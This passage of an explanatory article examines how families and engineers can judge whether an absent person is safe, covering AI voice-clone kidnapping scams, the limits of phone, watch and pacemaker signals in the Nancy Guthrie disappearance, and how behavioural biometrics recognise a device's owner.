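# Verifying that a person is safe from ambient device signals, and the surveillance cost

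## Why is a voice, a photo or a video no longer enough to show that someone is safe?

People have traditionally judged whether a relative was safe by hearing their voice or seeing their face. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording and generate photos and video that look real, so this evidence is weaker than it was. Families and security engineers have begun to treat ambient signals as evidence that an absent person is who they seem to be, is where they seem to be, and is all right. These signals are the data that phones, watches, medical implants and household devices produce automatically in ordinary use, such as a phone's location, a heartbeat on a watch, a person's typing rhythm or the wireless network a laptop has joined.

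"She is safe" combines claims about identity, presence and condition. Identity means that this is the right person. A grandfather who hears "it's me" on the phone and recognizes which grandson is speaking has established identity. Presence means that a device is with its owner. A mother who sees her son's phone at his school on a shared map has some evidence of presence, though he may have left the phone in a locker and gone to the beach. Condition means that the person is unhurt and free. A text saying that a hiker has reached the hut with sore feet is evidence of condition, provided the hiker wrote it.

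A phone call used to be enough to confirm who was speaking, because few strangers could imitate a daughter well enough to fool her mother. A conversation also showed that the daughter was alive at that moment. It was always weaker evidence that she was safe, because a captive may say she is fine because someone is threatening her.

### Proof of life

Proof of life is the evidence that a family or the police demand from a supposed kidnapper to show that the captive is alive and in the kidnapper's hands. A ransom note alone doesn't provide it. When the aviator Charles Lindbergh's toddler son was kidnapped, the note left on a windowsill demanded $50,000 but didn't prove that the writer had the child or that he was alive. In Michigan Public's *How the use of AI and 'deepfakes' plays a role* (2026), Joseph Lestrange, who spent 32 years in law enforcement, described the usual proof as a photo of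 the hostage holding that day's newspaper or a phone call with them. Negotiators can also ask a question that only the captive could answer, such as the name of a childhood pet.

A photo of someone holding the day's newspaper used to show that they were alive that day, because nobody could have taken it before the paper was printed. It also showed who the person was and gave some idea of their condition. Such a photo no longer proves any of this, since image generators can fake the face, the headline and the date. Video is no longer enough either. Heith Janke, the FBI's chief in Phoenix, said in February 2026 that investigators could no longer take a video as proof of life, after a television presenter's family had asked for such proof (Ortutay and White, 2026, *Savannah Guthrie's demand for mom's 'proof of life' is complicated*).

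A short phone call no longer shows that someone is safe, because their voice can be cloned, and a longer exchange is no guarantee either. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out about $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call with fakes of his company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. He had suspected fraud beforehand but dropped his doubts because everyone on the call looked and sounded familiar.

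Asking a private question is the most reliable check, because copying someone's voice doesn't copy their memories. But the answer, such as a pet's name, may be on social media, and the check works only if the kidnapper lets the captive answer.

### How a virtual kidnapping unfolds

In a virtual kidnapping, a criminal demands ransom for a person nobody has taken. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025), a public warning of 5 December 2025, describes how the scam usually works. The criminal finds photos of someone on social media or another public site and alters them. The criminal then texts a relative, claims to have kidnapped the person, and often threatens serious violence unless the ransom is paid at once. A photo or video that appears to show the captive follows. Close inspection often reveals mistakes, such as a missing tattoo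 or scar or wrong body proportions, so some criminals send the picture as a timed message that disappears before anyone can look closely.

The FBI advises people to take a screenshot of any such picture, ask whether the story makes sense, agree on a code word in advance, and always try to reach the loved one before considering payment. The advice to look for mistakes in the picture will become outdated first, since it depends on image generators continuing to make them, while trying to reach the person does not depend on the quality of the fake.

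Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, described a telephone fraud in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony for *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a Senate Aging Committee hearing on fraud against older Americans. At 10:22 on the morning of 14 May 2026, she answered a call from an unknown number. A man said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard her daughter Sarah crying and apologising. The man came back on the line and said that Sarah had witnessed a cocaine deal, that he worked for a Mexican cartel boss, and that he wanted $20,000.

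Del Mastro mouthed to her husband that someone had kidnapped Sarah, and left the house with the man still on the line. He told her to keep the phone charged, because if they lost touch she would not see her daughter again. Over the next five and a half hours he listened to everything she did, asked what was happening whenever she went quiet, and threatened to sell Sarah. She sent $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart. He claimed the transfer had failed and pressed her to send it again, and when she could not, he got another $500 from her through a Walgreens. When she locked her keys in the car, her husband came to get her and ended up sending $1,700 himself. About four hours into the call the parents heard the voice again, now sad and quiet, saying "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you." A second, harsher man took over, demanded another $2,000, and settled for the $1,200 they had left.

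That made $5,400, all in cash transfers that the recipients could collect within minutes. The man kept changing where he said he would release Sarah, and finally named the entrance of a Walmart in nearby Pittsburg. She was not there. Her mother rang her, and Sarah, who had never been in danger, answered quietly that she was at work and asked what was going on.

It is less certain that the voice was a clone than the headlines suggest. Good Morning America treated the use of AI as a suspicion, and the case for it is that the mother recognised her daughter's voice while the daughter was elsewhere. But the fraud did not rest on the voice alone. According to Del Mastro's testimony, the voice was on the line only twice in five and a half hours, each time for a few words of distress before a man took over again. The caller kept the mother's phone and attention occupied throughout, which stopped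 her from making the one call that ended the matter in seconds. That call worked because she chose the number. A criminal can control what the family hears when he rings them, but not who answers when they ring the daughter, unless he has also taken over her number. *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026) reports that the family now shares locations through their phones.

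### How common it is

Nobody has a good count of scams that use a faked voice, photo or video. The broadest estimate of fraud in general comes from Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults conducted early that year and funded by banks, telephone companies and technology firms. Six percent said someone had deceived them out of money in 2025, or an estimated 15.1 million people and roughly $68 billion nationally. Respondents described only the costliest scam in their household, so the total is probably low.

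Of the scams that victims described, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect, so the figure may miss cases such as a synthetic voice that a mother believed was real. It could also include cases where a victim mistook a human impostor for AI. The 12% covers every type of scam, including fake online shops and investment pitches, so it does not show how often kidnapping hoaxes use AI.

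The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud made up $632 million of that. "Distress" scams, in which a caller mimics a relative in trouble, accounted for a little over $5 million. Gallup found that victims reported only 7% of scams to federal law enforcement. If the same held for distress scams, which is a crude assumption, actual losses would be around $70 million, or a thousandth of Gallup's total. Cloned-voice emergencies are terrifying, but this evidence suggests they are still a small part of fraud.

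### Can listeners hear the difference?

People can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with a commercial tool and recruited 604 listeners. One group of 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes for a clone and its real source about 80% of the time, but the typical listener said yes for two different, similar-sounding people in only 11% of trials. The other 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or artificial. They identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

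*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners heard a clone as its source speaker 59% of the time, only 10 points below the 69% for two genuine recordings of the same person from different occasions. They also mistook two different real people of similar background for the same person 26% of the time, so in Del Mastro's call, a sobbing stranger might have passed for Sarah without any cloning.

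*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 human voices with their clones, using 50 listeners, and found that clones can sound as real as the originals. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), participants heard scam scripts read by actors and by synthetic voices, and sorted the clips correctly 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The exact score means little with 22 participants and 16 clips, and the synthetic voices were stock ones, not copies of anyone. More usefully, most listeners labelled five of the eight human recordings as AI, which suggests that a relative in real trouble may also sound fake.

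Practice doesn't seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgments.

Neither these experiments nor any others have tested whether parents can detect a clone of their own child's voice over the phone, which is the case families care about most. People recognise real voices better when they know the speaker, so a parent might catch a clone that strangers miss. Panic and a bad line make that harder.

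### How machines make the same two mistakes

Software that recognises people can make the same two kinds of error as a listener. The false accept rate is the share of other people's attempts that a system accepts as the owner's. The false reject rate is the share of the owner's attempts that it refuses. Both matter for passive authentication, which recognises a user from behaviour or surroundings without asking for a password, fingerprint or code.

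Suppose a phone scores typing rhythm from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles the owner's. The owner makes 200 attempts and other people make another 200. The maker has to choose the lowest score that counts as the owner (the numbers are invented):

| Lowest score that counts as the owner | Owner wrongly refused | Others wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| 65 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
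| 80 | 36 of 200 (18%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

Raising the threshold keeps more strangers out but also locks the owner out more often. At a threshold of 65, the system wrongly accepts 5% of other people's attempts and wrongly rejects 5% of the owner's. This shared rate is called the equal error rate, or EER. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number, but a bank or phone maker may choose a different threshold. The EER also depends heavily on who the other people were, because strangers typing normally are easier to keep out than someone imitating the owner.

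Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models on matching recordings to speakers, and the best four had equal error rates below 2%. But the test labels each clone as the person it copies, so a model that accepts the clone is scored as correct. They warn that a bank's voice login trained on such labels would probably let clones in. They propose training on human judgments instead, so that software can flag the clones that listeners would hear as someone else. That might help a bank, where no human is listening, but it would help a family less, because the clones that deceive families are the ones people believe.

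Other software tries to judge whether a recording is synthetic. Lestrange calls the tools in federal forensic laboratories very effective, but examiners need time to reach a conclusion, and local police may not have such tools. According to Barrington and colleagues, detection methods mostly work on finished recordings, not on calls in progress. Checking calls as they happen would require software to monitor every phone line, which they point out raises privacy problems.

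## What do signals from a person's devices reveal, and what do they leave unknown?

The sensors in a phone or watch measure physical things, such as radio signals, acceleration or the light that skin reflects, and software turns the measurements into statements like "at school" or "asleep". No sensor measures safety directly, so a relative has to infer it from these statements. How much they can conclude depends on what the sensor measured, its range and the age of the reading.

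### What each signal measures

Satellite positioning gives the most precise location outdoors. A phone compares the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position, usually to within about five metres under open sky. Tall buildings reflect the signals, which can shift the reported position to the next street, and the signals barely reach indoors. The satellites only transmit, so a relative sees the position only if the phone has a connection to send it. When the connection fails, a shared map usually keeps showing the last position it received, which may be hours old.

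Mobile networks locate phones less precisely. To deliver calls, a network records which mast each phone is using. The mast may be a few hundred metres away in a city or tens of kilometres away in open country, so the record shows only the phone's approximate area.

Wi-Fi positioning works indoors and is often accurate to within tens of metres. The phone lists the routers it can detect and looks them up in a database of router locations. A family that moves house and takes its router may appear at the old address until the database is updated.

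Motion sensors in a phone or watch measure acceleration and rotation many times a second. Software uses these measurements to count steps, distinguish walking from driving and detect falls. The sensors measure only the device's movement. A relative normally sees a summary such as the day's step count, which would also rise if a stranger carried the phone.

A watch measures the pulse by shining green light into the wrist. Blood absorbs green light, so less light comes back each time the heart pushes blood through the skin. Many watches take a reading every few minutes when the wearer is still, and a loose strap or cold skin can spoil it. Watches also detect whether they are on a wrist, and most can lock themselves when someone takes them off.

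Bluetooth is a short-range radio that links a phone to nearby devices such as a watch, a car or a pacemaker, an implant that keeps the heart from beating too slowly. A live link shows that the two devices are close together, often within ten metres and sometimes much closer. Heart implants are designed to connect only intermittently. In its patient guide, *Get started with the MyCareLink Heart mobile app*, Medtronic asks patients to keep the phone nearby for at least three hours a day, so the system tolerates being disconnected for up to 21 hours a day.

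The data can also be old by the time anyone reads it. In *Can a Cardiac Pacemaker Help Find a Missing Person?*, Phil Englert, who handles medical device security at Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, explains that a modern pacemaker connects to a phone app, which sends the heart data to the manufacturer's cloud. A doctor then logs in to look at it, usually during office hours. A watch that displays the data gets it from the phone. Medtronic warns that data from one of its implanted heart monitors can take up to 24 hours to reach the company's network.

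Phones log when someone last unlocked them, to the second. A correct PIN shows only that somebody knew it. A fingerprint or face match is better evidence that the owner unlocked the phone. If nobody has unlocked a phone for ten hours, its owner is most often asleep or busy.

A doorbell camera covers a few metres in front of the door. It usually starts recording when something moves and sends the video to the manufacturer, which may keep it only for customers who pay. Unlike location signals, the camera can record a person directly, but it misses what happens after she walks out of view.

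A smart electricity meter records how much power a whole home uses, typically every 15 to 60 minutes, and households often see the figures only the next day. A jump at seven in the morning suggests that someone is up and has put the kettle on, but a heating timer can cause the same jump, and a fridge uses power even when nobody is home.

### From a reading to "she is safe"

Suppose a father checks his daughter's shared data at 8:15 p.m. Her watch shows a pulse of 68 and her phone is at a friend's flat, so he concludes that she is safe. He reached that conclusion in five steps, any of which could be wrong for a harmless reason.

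1. The reading describes the device as it is now. If the phone's battery went flat at six, the map may still show the friend's flat long after she has left.
2. The device is on a body. She may have left the phone in her friend's car, or the watch on a table. A watch on a table should show no pulse, but optical sensors do occasionally report one from an object.
3. It is the right body. Her friend may have asked to try on the watch.
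4. She is alive. A fresh pulse from the right wrist settles this, which makes heart rate the most informative signal a watch produces. The lack of a pulse settles nothing, because she may have taken the watch off to have a shower.
5. She is unhurt and free. A pulse of 68 fits a girl watching television, and it also fits a girl with a sprained ankle or a captive who has been sitting quietly for an hour. A pulse of 150 fits terror, but she may be running for a bus.

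Some signals let the father skip a step, as when a fingerprint unlock links the signal directly to the right person's body. No signal in the catalogue gets him through the fifth step, because being free isn't a physical quantity that a phone or watch can measure. It is harder to say whether these devices can at least detect injury or threat, because that depends on how well software interprets changes in the readings.

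When a signal disappears, the father cannot tell why. Medtronic says its heart app may show a connection problem because Bluetooth is off, the phone has no internet connection, someone has closed the app, or the phone and patient are more than 5 feet (1.5 metres) apart. The app would show the same message whether the patient had been kidnapped without the phone or had gone to the bathroom without it.

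### The disappearance of Nancy Guthrie

Nancy Guthrie, 84, the mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, lived alone near Tucson, Arizona. She vanished from her home in the early hours of 1 February 2026, and her family asked for proof of life that month. Her home and her body both contained connected devices, so the case shows what ambient signals can and can't establish when someone really is missing.

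The county sheriff, Chris Nanos, gave a timeline four days later. Wolfe (*Investigators detail new timeline in Nancy Guthrie’s late-night disappearance*) and the Tucson news site #ThisIsTucson reported it. The right-hand column adds a harmless event that would have left the same trace.

| Time | What the sheriff reported | What else would leave this trace |
|---|---|---|
| 9:48 p.m., 31 January | Garage door opens, then closes at 9:50, as relatives bring her home from dinner | Anyone with a door opener |
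| 1:47 a.m., 1 February | Doorbell camera disconnects | Flat battery or a Wi-Fi fault |
| 2:12 a.m. | Camera software detects movement | An animal |
| 2:28 a.m. | Pacemaker disconnects from the app on her phone | Phone switched off, app closed, or a walk to another room |
| 11:56 a.m. | Relatives arrive and find her gone | |

The garage door alone would prove little, but her family had just dropped her off, so there is good evidence that she was home at about 9:48. The sheriff is assuming that she then went to bed.

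A doorbell camera that disconnects at 1:47 a.m. would not normally worry anyone. Nine days later, the FBI released footage recovered from backend systems that showed an armed, masked person who appeared to be tampering with the camera (OPB, 2026). A flat battery was no longer a plausible explanation. The movement detected at 2:12 is weaker evidence. Nanos first said that the software had detected a person, then later that it could have been an animal. There was no video to check because Guthrie had no subscription, and reports are unclear about whether the doorbell camera or another camera detected the movement.

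At 2:28 the pacemaker lost its connection to the phone. Investigators found the phone in the house, so Guthrie most likely moved away from it. She was probably still close to it until about 2:28, some 41 minutes after the camera disconnected. The lost connection doesn't establish that she left the house then, because the link had a range of a few feet and would also have broken if she had gone to the kitchen or if someone had made her go to the front door. Andrew McCabe, a law enforcement analyst for CNN, thought the time could indicate when someone took her from the home, and many reports have treated it that way, but this is an inference.

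Some accounts of the case assume that she left an Apple Watch behind with the phone. A ransom note mentioned such a watch, but the sheriff's timeline does not, and officials have publicly confirmed only the phone. Even if the watch was on her bedside table, it would reveal little about the pacemaker, since the two never connect directly.

### Who noticed

Guthrie missed church on Sunday morning, which was unlike her, and a friend from the congregation rang her family. Relatives reached the house at 11:56 and called the police at 12:03. By then the pacemaker had been disconnected from the phone for nine and a half hours, but no device had raised the alarm.

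The devices had recorded signs of trouble, but nobody was watching the records, for good reason. A heart app that alerted the family whenever a patient walked away from her phone would do so several times a day, and they would soon ignore it. Medtronic's app for its implanted heart monitor waits four days without contact before notifying the patient, with instructions on how to reconnect. Guthrie's device may be a different make with different rules, but under Medtronic's rules, her app would have sent its first notification on Thursday, to the phone she no longer had after being kidnapped.

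The friend at church knew what Guthrie normally did on a Sunday, information the devices lacked, so she could tell that something was wrong without knowing where Guthrie was.

### What the pacemaker could show

The disconnection showed that Guthrie and her phone had separated, but not where she went, whether anyone was with her, or whether she was alive. According to International Business Times UK, Laurence Epstein, a cardiologist who runs the heart rhythm service at Northwell Health in New York, said that a pacemaker "is not a GPS chip". He said it keeps working without the phone, so a lost link does not mean that the heart has stopped.

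A pacemaker can hold much better evidence about the body than a link status, provided somebody can read it. *How a Pacemaker Led Police To Accuse Someone With Arson* (Reisinger, 2017) describes the case of Ross Compton of Ohio, who said he had thrown belongings out of a window during a fire at his home. Police obtained the data from his pacemaker, a cardiologist reviewed his heart rate and rhythms, and prosecutors charged him with arson and insurance fraud. Compton said he was innocent. Police could read Compton's implant because they had access to him, but any record of Guthrie's heart after 2:28 would have been in her chest, where nobody could read it.

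Investigators tried to find the implant by its radio signal. In mid-February the sheriff's department said it was trying to locate the device with the manufacturer's help (Deseret News, 2026). Unnamed law enforcement sources told CBS News that a helicopter carrying a Bluetooth detector had flown low and slowly over the area (*How "signal sniffer" technology is being used in the search*).

David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency who built a detector of this kind, told CBS that the low-energy Bluetooth in a pacemaker normally reaches 10 to 15 feet and that the implant transmits only once every two to three minutes. He picked up a test signal from about 800 feet by putting an amplifier and a better antenna on a drone.

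That is an impressive extension, but the range is still small compared with a desert. A drone that can hear 800 feet in every direction has a circle of reception 1,600 feet across. To be sure of catching one transmission, it must take about three minutes to cross that circle, so it can fly no faster than six miles an hour. At best, it covers a little under two square miles an hour. Searching everything within ten miles of the house would take roughly 170 hours of flying, not counting overlap between passes or concrete and metal that block the signal. The fleet of 50 or 60 drones that Kennedy suggested could do it in an afternoon. But a car that left at 2:28 and averaged 50 miles an hour would have been more than 450 miles away by the time the family reached the house.

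International Business Times' *Nancy Guthrie Update* (2026) reports a November interview in which Kennedy likewise said the method could find her only if she was still in the area. He said the FBI had discussed the design with him and then told him it would carry on without him. The bureau has not said publicly whether it used his technique. A retired New York police commander has criticised the refusal of outside help. Nobody outside the investigation knows how much ground the official search covered or how sensitive its equipment was, so if it found no signal, that is weak evidence that she is not in the area.

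If a drone did pick up the signal, it would be excellent evidence of identity and presence, because a surgeon put the device inside one particular woman and she cannot leave it behind. It would be almost no evidence of her condition. Kennedy was certain that the implant would keep transmitting after its owner's death, and the battery in such a device lasts six to ten years. A watch's pulse reading, by contrast, shows that somebody is alive but not who it is.

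The best evidence about Guthrie's condition came from sources other than her devices. Laboratory tests showed that blood on the porch was hers, though Nanos called the amount minimal. He also warned that several days without her medication could be fatal.

### The ransom notes

Devices could not verify the claims in the ransom notes. KGUN9 (2026), a Tucson television station, received the first note on 2 February. It told Savannah Guthrie that her mother was a captive and demanded $4 million in bitcoin by 5 p.m. that Thursday, or $6 million after that. According to the head of the news site TMZ, which also received a note, it described Nancy Guthrie as "OK, but scared". It gave the family no way to reply, so they could not ask a question only she could answer or demand a photo.

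Heith Janke of the FBI confirmed that the note mentioned an Apple Watch and a floodlight at the house. Details that only someone who had been there could know can help distinguish a kidnapper from a hoaxer. The floodlight is a poor test because passers-by can see it. The watch is somewhat better, though friends and anyone who had seen Nancy Guthrie wearing it would also know about it. Neither detail shows whether she was alive when the note was written, and in early February the FBI said it could not confirm that any of the notes were genuine. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *One week since Nancy Guthrie was last seen, here's what we know* (2026), the family asked for proof that she was alive and that the writer had her.

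At least one demand was a fraud, and a California man faces charges over a message he sent directly to the family. On 31 July the sheriff's department published the contents of two notes, hoping somebody would recognise the writing style. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the second note indicated that Guthrie had died shortly after the kidnapping. Authorities had not said whether she was alive, and the second note does not prove that she is dead, just as the first did not prove that she was "OK".

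### Where the case stands

Guthrie was still missing on 2 December 2026, according to The News International's *Nancy Guthrie case* (2026). The FBI has called the masked man on the doorbell video a suspect since February but has not identified him. At the start of November, CNN's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026) reported that authorities had not named a suspect or person of interest. Investigators had dismissed a new ransom text in September, and in late October some travelled to Florida to consult scientists about the DNA evidence.

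Investigators have published no evidence for the widely repeated reports that someone took her to Mexico. In August the sheriff's department announced that human remains had been found in the desert about 15 miles from her home. Officials said there was no indication of a link to her, and a senior official told CNN that investigators did not believe there was one, although they had not formally ruled it out.

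### What each signal supports

The table assumes that the reading is recent and that nobody has tampered with the device.

| Signal | Identity: the right person | Presence: the device is with them | Condition: unhurt and free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, mast or Wi-Fi location | No | Weak: locates the device only | No |
| Motion | Weak | Weak: something is moving the device | Weak: rules out very little |
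| Wrist detection | No | Good that it is on somebody's wrist | No |
| Heart rate from a watch | Weak | Good that it is on somebody's wrist | Shows that the wearer is alive, no more |
| Bluetooth link between phone and watch | No | Weak: both may be on the same table | No |
| Bluetooth link between phone and implant | Strong | Strong while the link lasts | No |
| Unlock with a PIN | Weak: somebody knew the code | Weak | No |
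| Unlock with a finger or face | Good | Good at that moment | Weak: someone may have forced her |
| Doorbell camera | Good if the face is clear | Shows the person, not her phone or watch | Weak, and only for those seconds |
| Electricity use | No | No | Weak: someone may be at home |

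## How does a device recognise its owner without asking?

People walk differently, and a phone's raw sensor data preserves much of the difference, although its step count alone doesn't show who is carrying it. Software can compare a new recording with the owner's earlier ones and estimate whether the same person made them. Measurements of how a person acts that are used in this way, such as gait, typing rhythm or touch strokes, are called behavioural biometrics. Continuous authentication means repeating the comparison throughout use, not only at login. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it session monitoring.

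Engineers like recognising a phone's owner without asking because a PIN or fingerprint checks the user only at the moment of unlocking. A thief who grabs an unlocked phone gets whatever the lock protected. It interests families because a shared map shows where a phone is, and recognition could in principle also show who is holding it.

### From enrolment to lock

These systems follow much the same steps whatever they measure. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz, 2026) describes one with all its settings. It uses the front camera to recognise a physical trait, the user's face, but the same steps would work for behaviours such as walking or typing rhythm.

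The system first collects samples known to come from the owner, a step called enrolment. Here the owner follows a moving dot around the screen with her nose, once clockwise and once anticlockwise. The system keeps 50 frames that show her head from the front, left, right, above and below.

Next, in a step called feature extraction, a neural network reduces each frame to a list of 512 numbers, because most of the detail in a photo concerns the light and the background. Lists from two pictures should be similar if, and only if, both show the same face. The 50 lists are the system's model of the owner.

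Once a second, the camera takes a new frame, the network turns it into 512 numbers, and the system compares them with all 50 stored lists. Each comparison gives a score between −1 and 1. The system uses a score near the top of the 50, so that lists made from frames at a different angle don't lower the owner's result.

One frame is poor evidence, since the owner may have turned to look for her bus. The system therefore keeps a running trust level, which starts at 1 after a PIN or fingerprint. While a face is in view, it updates the level like this:

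new trust = w × old trust + (1 − w) × latest score, where w = e^(−t/45)

Here t is the number of seconds since the last update. With one update a second, w is about 0.978, so each frame contributes only about 2% of the new trust level. When the camera finds no face, there is no score to mix in, and the trust level shrinks by about 1.7% a second. If it falls below 0.5, the phone locks, and the user has to enter a PIN or give a fingerprint.

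The formula gives these trust levels if the owner puts the phone down, or if a stranger whose face scores a steady 0.12 takes it from her:

| Seconds | No face in view | Stranger in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.51 (locks at 42) | 0.48 (locked at 38) |

The stranger has more than half a minute, long enough to send a message in the owner's name. Changing the 45 in the formula to 20 would lock him out after 17 seconds, but the owner's bad frames would also lower the level faster.

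A trust level falls steadily when no evidence arrives, so it can't go out of date the way a position on a shared map can. This makes it useful to anyone who wants to know about an absent person.

### What differs between people

A touchscreen detects a finger by the change in electrical charge across a grid of electrodes. The phone uses these changes to calculate where each stroke started and ended, how fast it moved, how much it curved and how large the contact was. Strokes differ from person to person because people have thumbs of different lengths, hold the phone in one hand or two, and develop different habits.

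In *BioMoTouch*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) read the touchscreen's grid itself as a coarse picture of 27 by 15 cells, 20 times a second. They found that the pattern reflects the shape of the fingertip and its bones. Motion sensors also record how the phone tilts and recoils under the press, 200 times a second. The software picks out the patch where the finger is, ignores disturbances such as water droplets or a sleeve, and finds the jolt from the same press in the motion data. Neural networks then reduce the two recordings to a single list of 320 numbers.

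The software models the owner as a boundary around her own presses and treats anything outside it as someone else. It has to learn from her alone because a phone has no samples from whoever will steal it. The networks that extract the features need other people's data, but only once. The researchers trained them on 15 people and then enrolled 23 others without retraining.

All of this took place in controlled conditions. The main data came from seated volunteers who pressed a marked spot with a thumb for 0.8 seconds at a time, which is very different from scrolling on a bus.

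A device can use typing rhythm to recognise its owner. Software measures how long each key stays down and how long the finger takes to reach the next one. Someone who types "the" hundreds of times a day does it with a consistent rhythm, which depends on practice, which fingers she uses and the languages she writes. The rhythm changes when she uses a new keyboard or types with one hand. The timings are most informative when the software knows which keys they belong to, so a system that measures typing closely could also record what people write.

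A phone can recognise its owner by gait. When the phone is in a pocket, its acceleration repeats with every stride, so software can cut the recording into strides and compare how long they last, how sharp the jolt is when the heel lands, and how the left leg differs from the right. Leg length, weight, muscle strength and old injuries all affect these measurements. So do high heels, a heavy rucksack or moving the phone from a pocket to a handbag, which is why a system needs samples from more than one day. The method works only while the person is walking, so it can't recognise someone who is locked in a room and sitting still.

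Pulse rate can't identify a person, because a pulse of 68 could belong to almost anyone. The shape of the heartbeat is more useful. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and its shape depends on the heart's size, its position in the chest and the thickness of its walls. But most watches record an ECG only when the wearer rests a finger of the other hand on the case for about half a minute, so it isn't an ambient signal. A watch's optical sensor works all day and records a pulse wave whose shape depends partly on how stiff the arteries are, but movement easily distorts the recording.

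Ordinary smartwatches rely on a passcode and an automatic lock, which Apple's *System security for watchOS* calls wrist detection. The wearer enters the passcode when she puts the watch on, and it stays unlocked while it remains in contact with her skin. The watch doesn't recognise her body, but unbroken contact is good evidence that she is the person who entered the code. If she takes it off for a friend to try, it locks.

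Context can help a phone recognise its owner, because the phone's usual places, the Wi-Fi networks around it and the Bluetooth devices it detects make a distinctive combination. Many people use the same coffee shop, but few of them also have the same home, office and gym.

In *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing*, Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues (2026) took ambient signals from the logs that an Android phone already keeps, without using its motion sensors or camera. They trained three language models on 13,058 log entries from one phone over a week. The first predicts which network addresses and Bluetooth devices should appear next, given the last 50 events. If the phone joins an unknown router, the score drops because the model gave that address a very low probability. The second learns how long the battery usually takes to gain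 or lose one percent, and checks for contradictions, such as a battery that drains while the phone is plugged in. The third learns which Wi-Fi networks appear together and how strong each one's signal normally is.

The researchers tested the models with anomalies they had planted in the data and with harmless changes in the Wi-Fi. These tests show whether software can notice a change in a phone's routine, but not whether it can notice that someone else has the phone, since a thief who stayed in the owner's flat would leave much of the routine intact. Context is therefore mostly evidence about the device, and it is evidence of identity only if we assume that other people would take the phone somewhere else.

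### How the signals add up

No single behaviour is distinctive enough to identify the owner, so systems combine several. The natural tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a signal is if the owner has the phone than if someone else does. If a certain kind of swipe appears in 80% of the owner's samples and 20% of other people's, seeing it gives a ratio of 4 in the owner's favour.

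Suppose the odds are even to begin with, touch gives a ratio of 4, gait gives 6 and a familiar Wi-Fi network gives 10. If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply:

1 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 240

The odds are now 240 to 1 that the owner has the phone, a probability of 99.6%. Starting odds of 1 to 1 are pessimistic for an ordinary afternoon, when the person using a phone is nearly always its owner, but they are reasonable if there is already cause for suspicion.

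Much of that confidence came from the Wi-Fi, which counts for 10 only if an intruder would probably have taken the phone away from the owner's usual network. If the intruder lives in the same home, the phone would be on that network whoever was holding it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds fall to 24 to 1, or 96%. A ratio can also drop below 1. If the owner is travelling and her phone joins a hotel network, which would be five times more likely if a thief had it, the same touch and gait leave odds of about 5 to 1, and she may have to prove who she is.

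Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the signals are independent, and they often aren't. Touch and gait both depend on the build of the body. Say that 60% of the owner's walks match her model and 10% of other people's do, which is the ratio of 6. If touch and gait were unrelated, 2% of other people would match on both (20% of 10%), against 48% of the owner's samples, and the combined ratio would be 24. But people who touch a screen as she does are more likely to be her size, so perhaps 30% of them also walk as she does. Now 6% of other people match on both, and the combined ratio is 8. (The numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is typical.)

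| If it isn't the owner, it is | Calculation | Odds on the owner | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a stranger, signals independent | 4 × 6 × 10 | 240 to 1 | 99.6% |
| someone in the same home, signals independent | 4 × 6 × 1 | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| someone in the same home, touch and gait related | 8 × 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The last row could easily describe a sister.

Several signals can also stop matching the owner at once. If she sprains an ankle and has to use crutches, both her gait and the way she holds her phone change. A system that treats these changes as independent evidence counts the same injury against her twice.

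Ling and colleagues avoid multiplication for a related reason. A system that checks the finger and the movement separately may accept a press in which each looks right but the two don't belong together. Their network instead learns how the finger's contact and the phone's recoil normally go together. In their tests, the equal error rate was about 1% with either signal alone and 0.27% with both.

Lantzos and colleagues treat their three scores as a single point in space and store the points from the phone's normal week. A new point raises an alarm if it is farther from its five nearest stored points than 99.9% of normal readings are. This catches odd combinations, such as office Wi-Fi with slow overnight battery drain, where each is normal but perhaps not both at once. The drawback is that the method treats whatever happened during that week as normal.

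### What banks and phones use

Google once planned something close to a general trust score. Project Abacus, which its research group ATAP presented in 2015, combined typing, speech, the user's face and other signals into a running estimate of whether the owner was using the phone. Google hoped people could stop typing passwords. In 2016 it announced that banks would test the system and that every Android developer would have access by the end of the year, but Abacus never became a standard part of Android.

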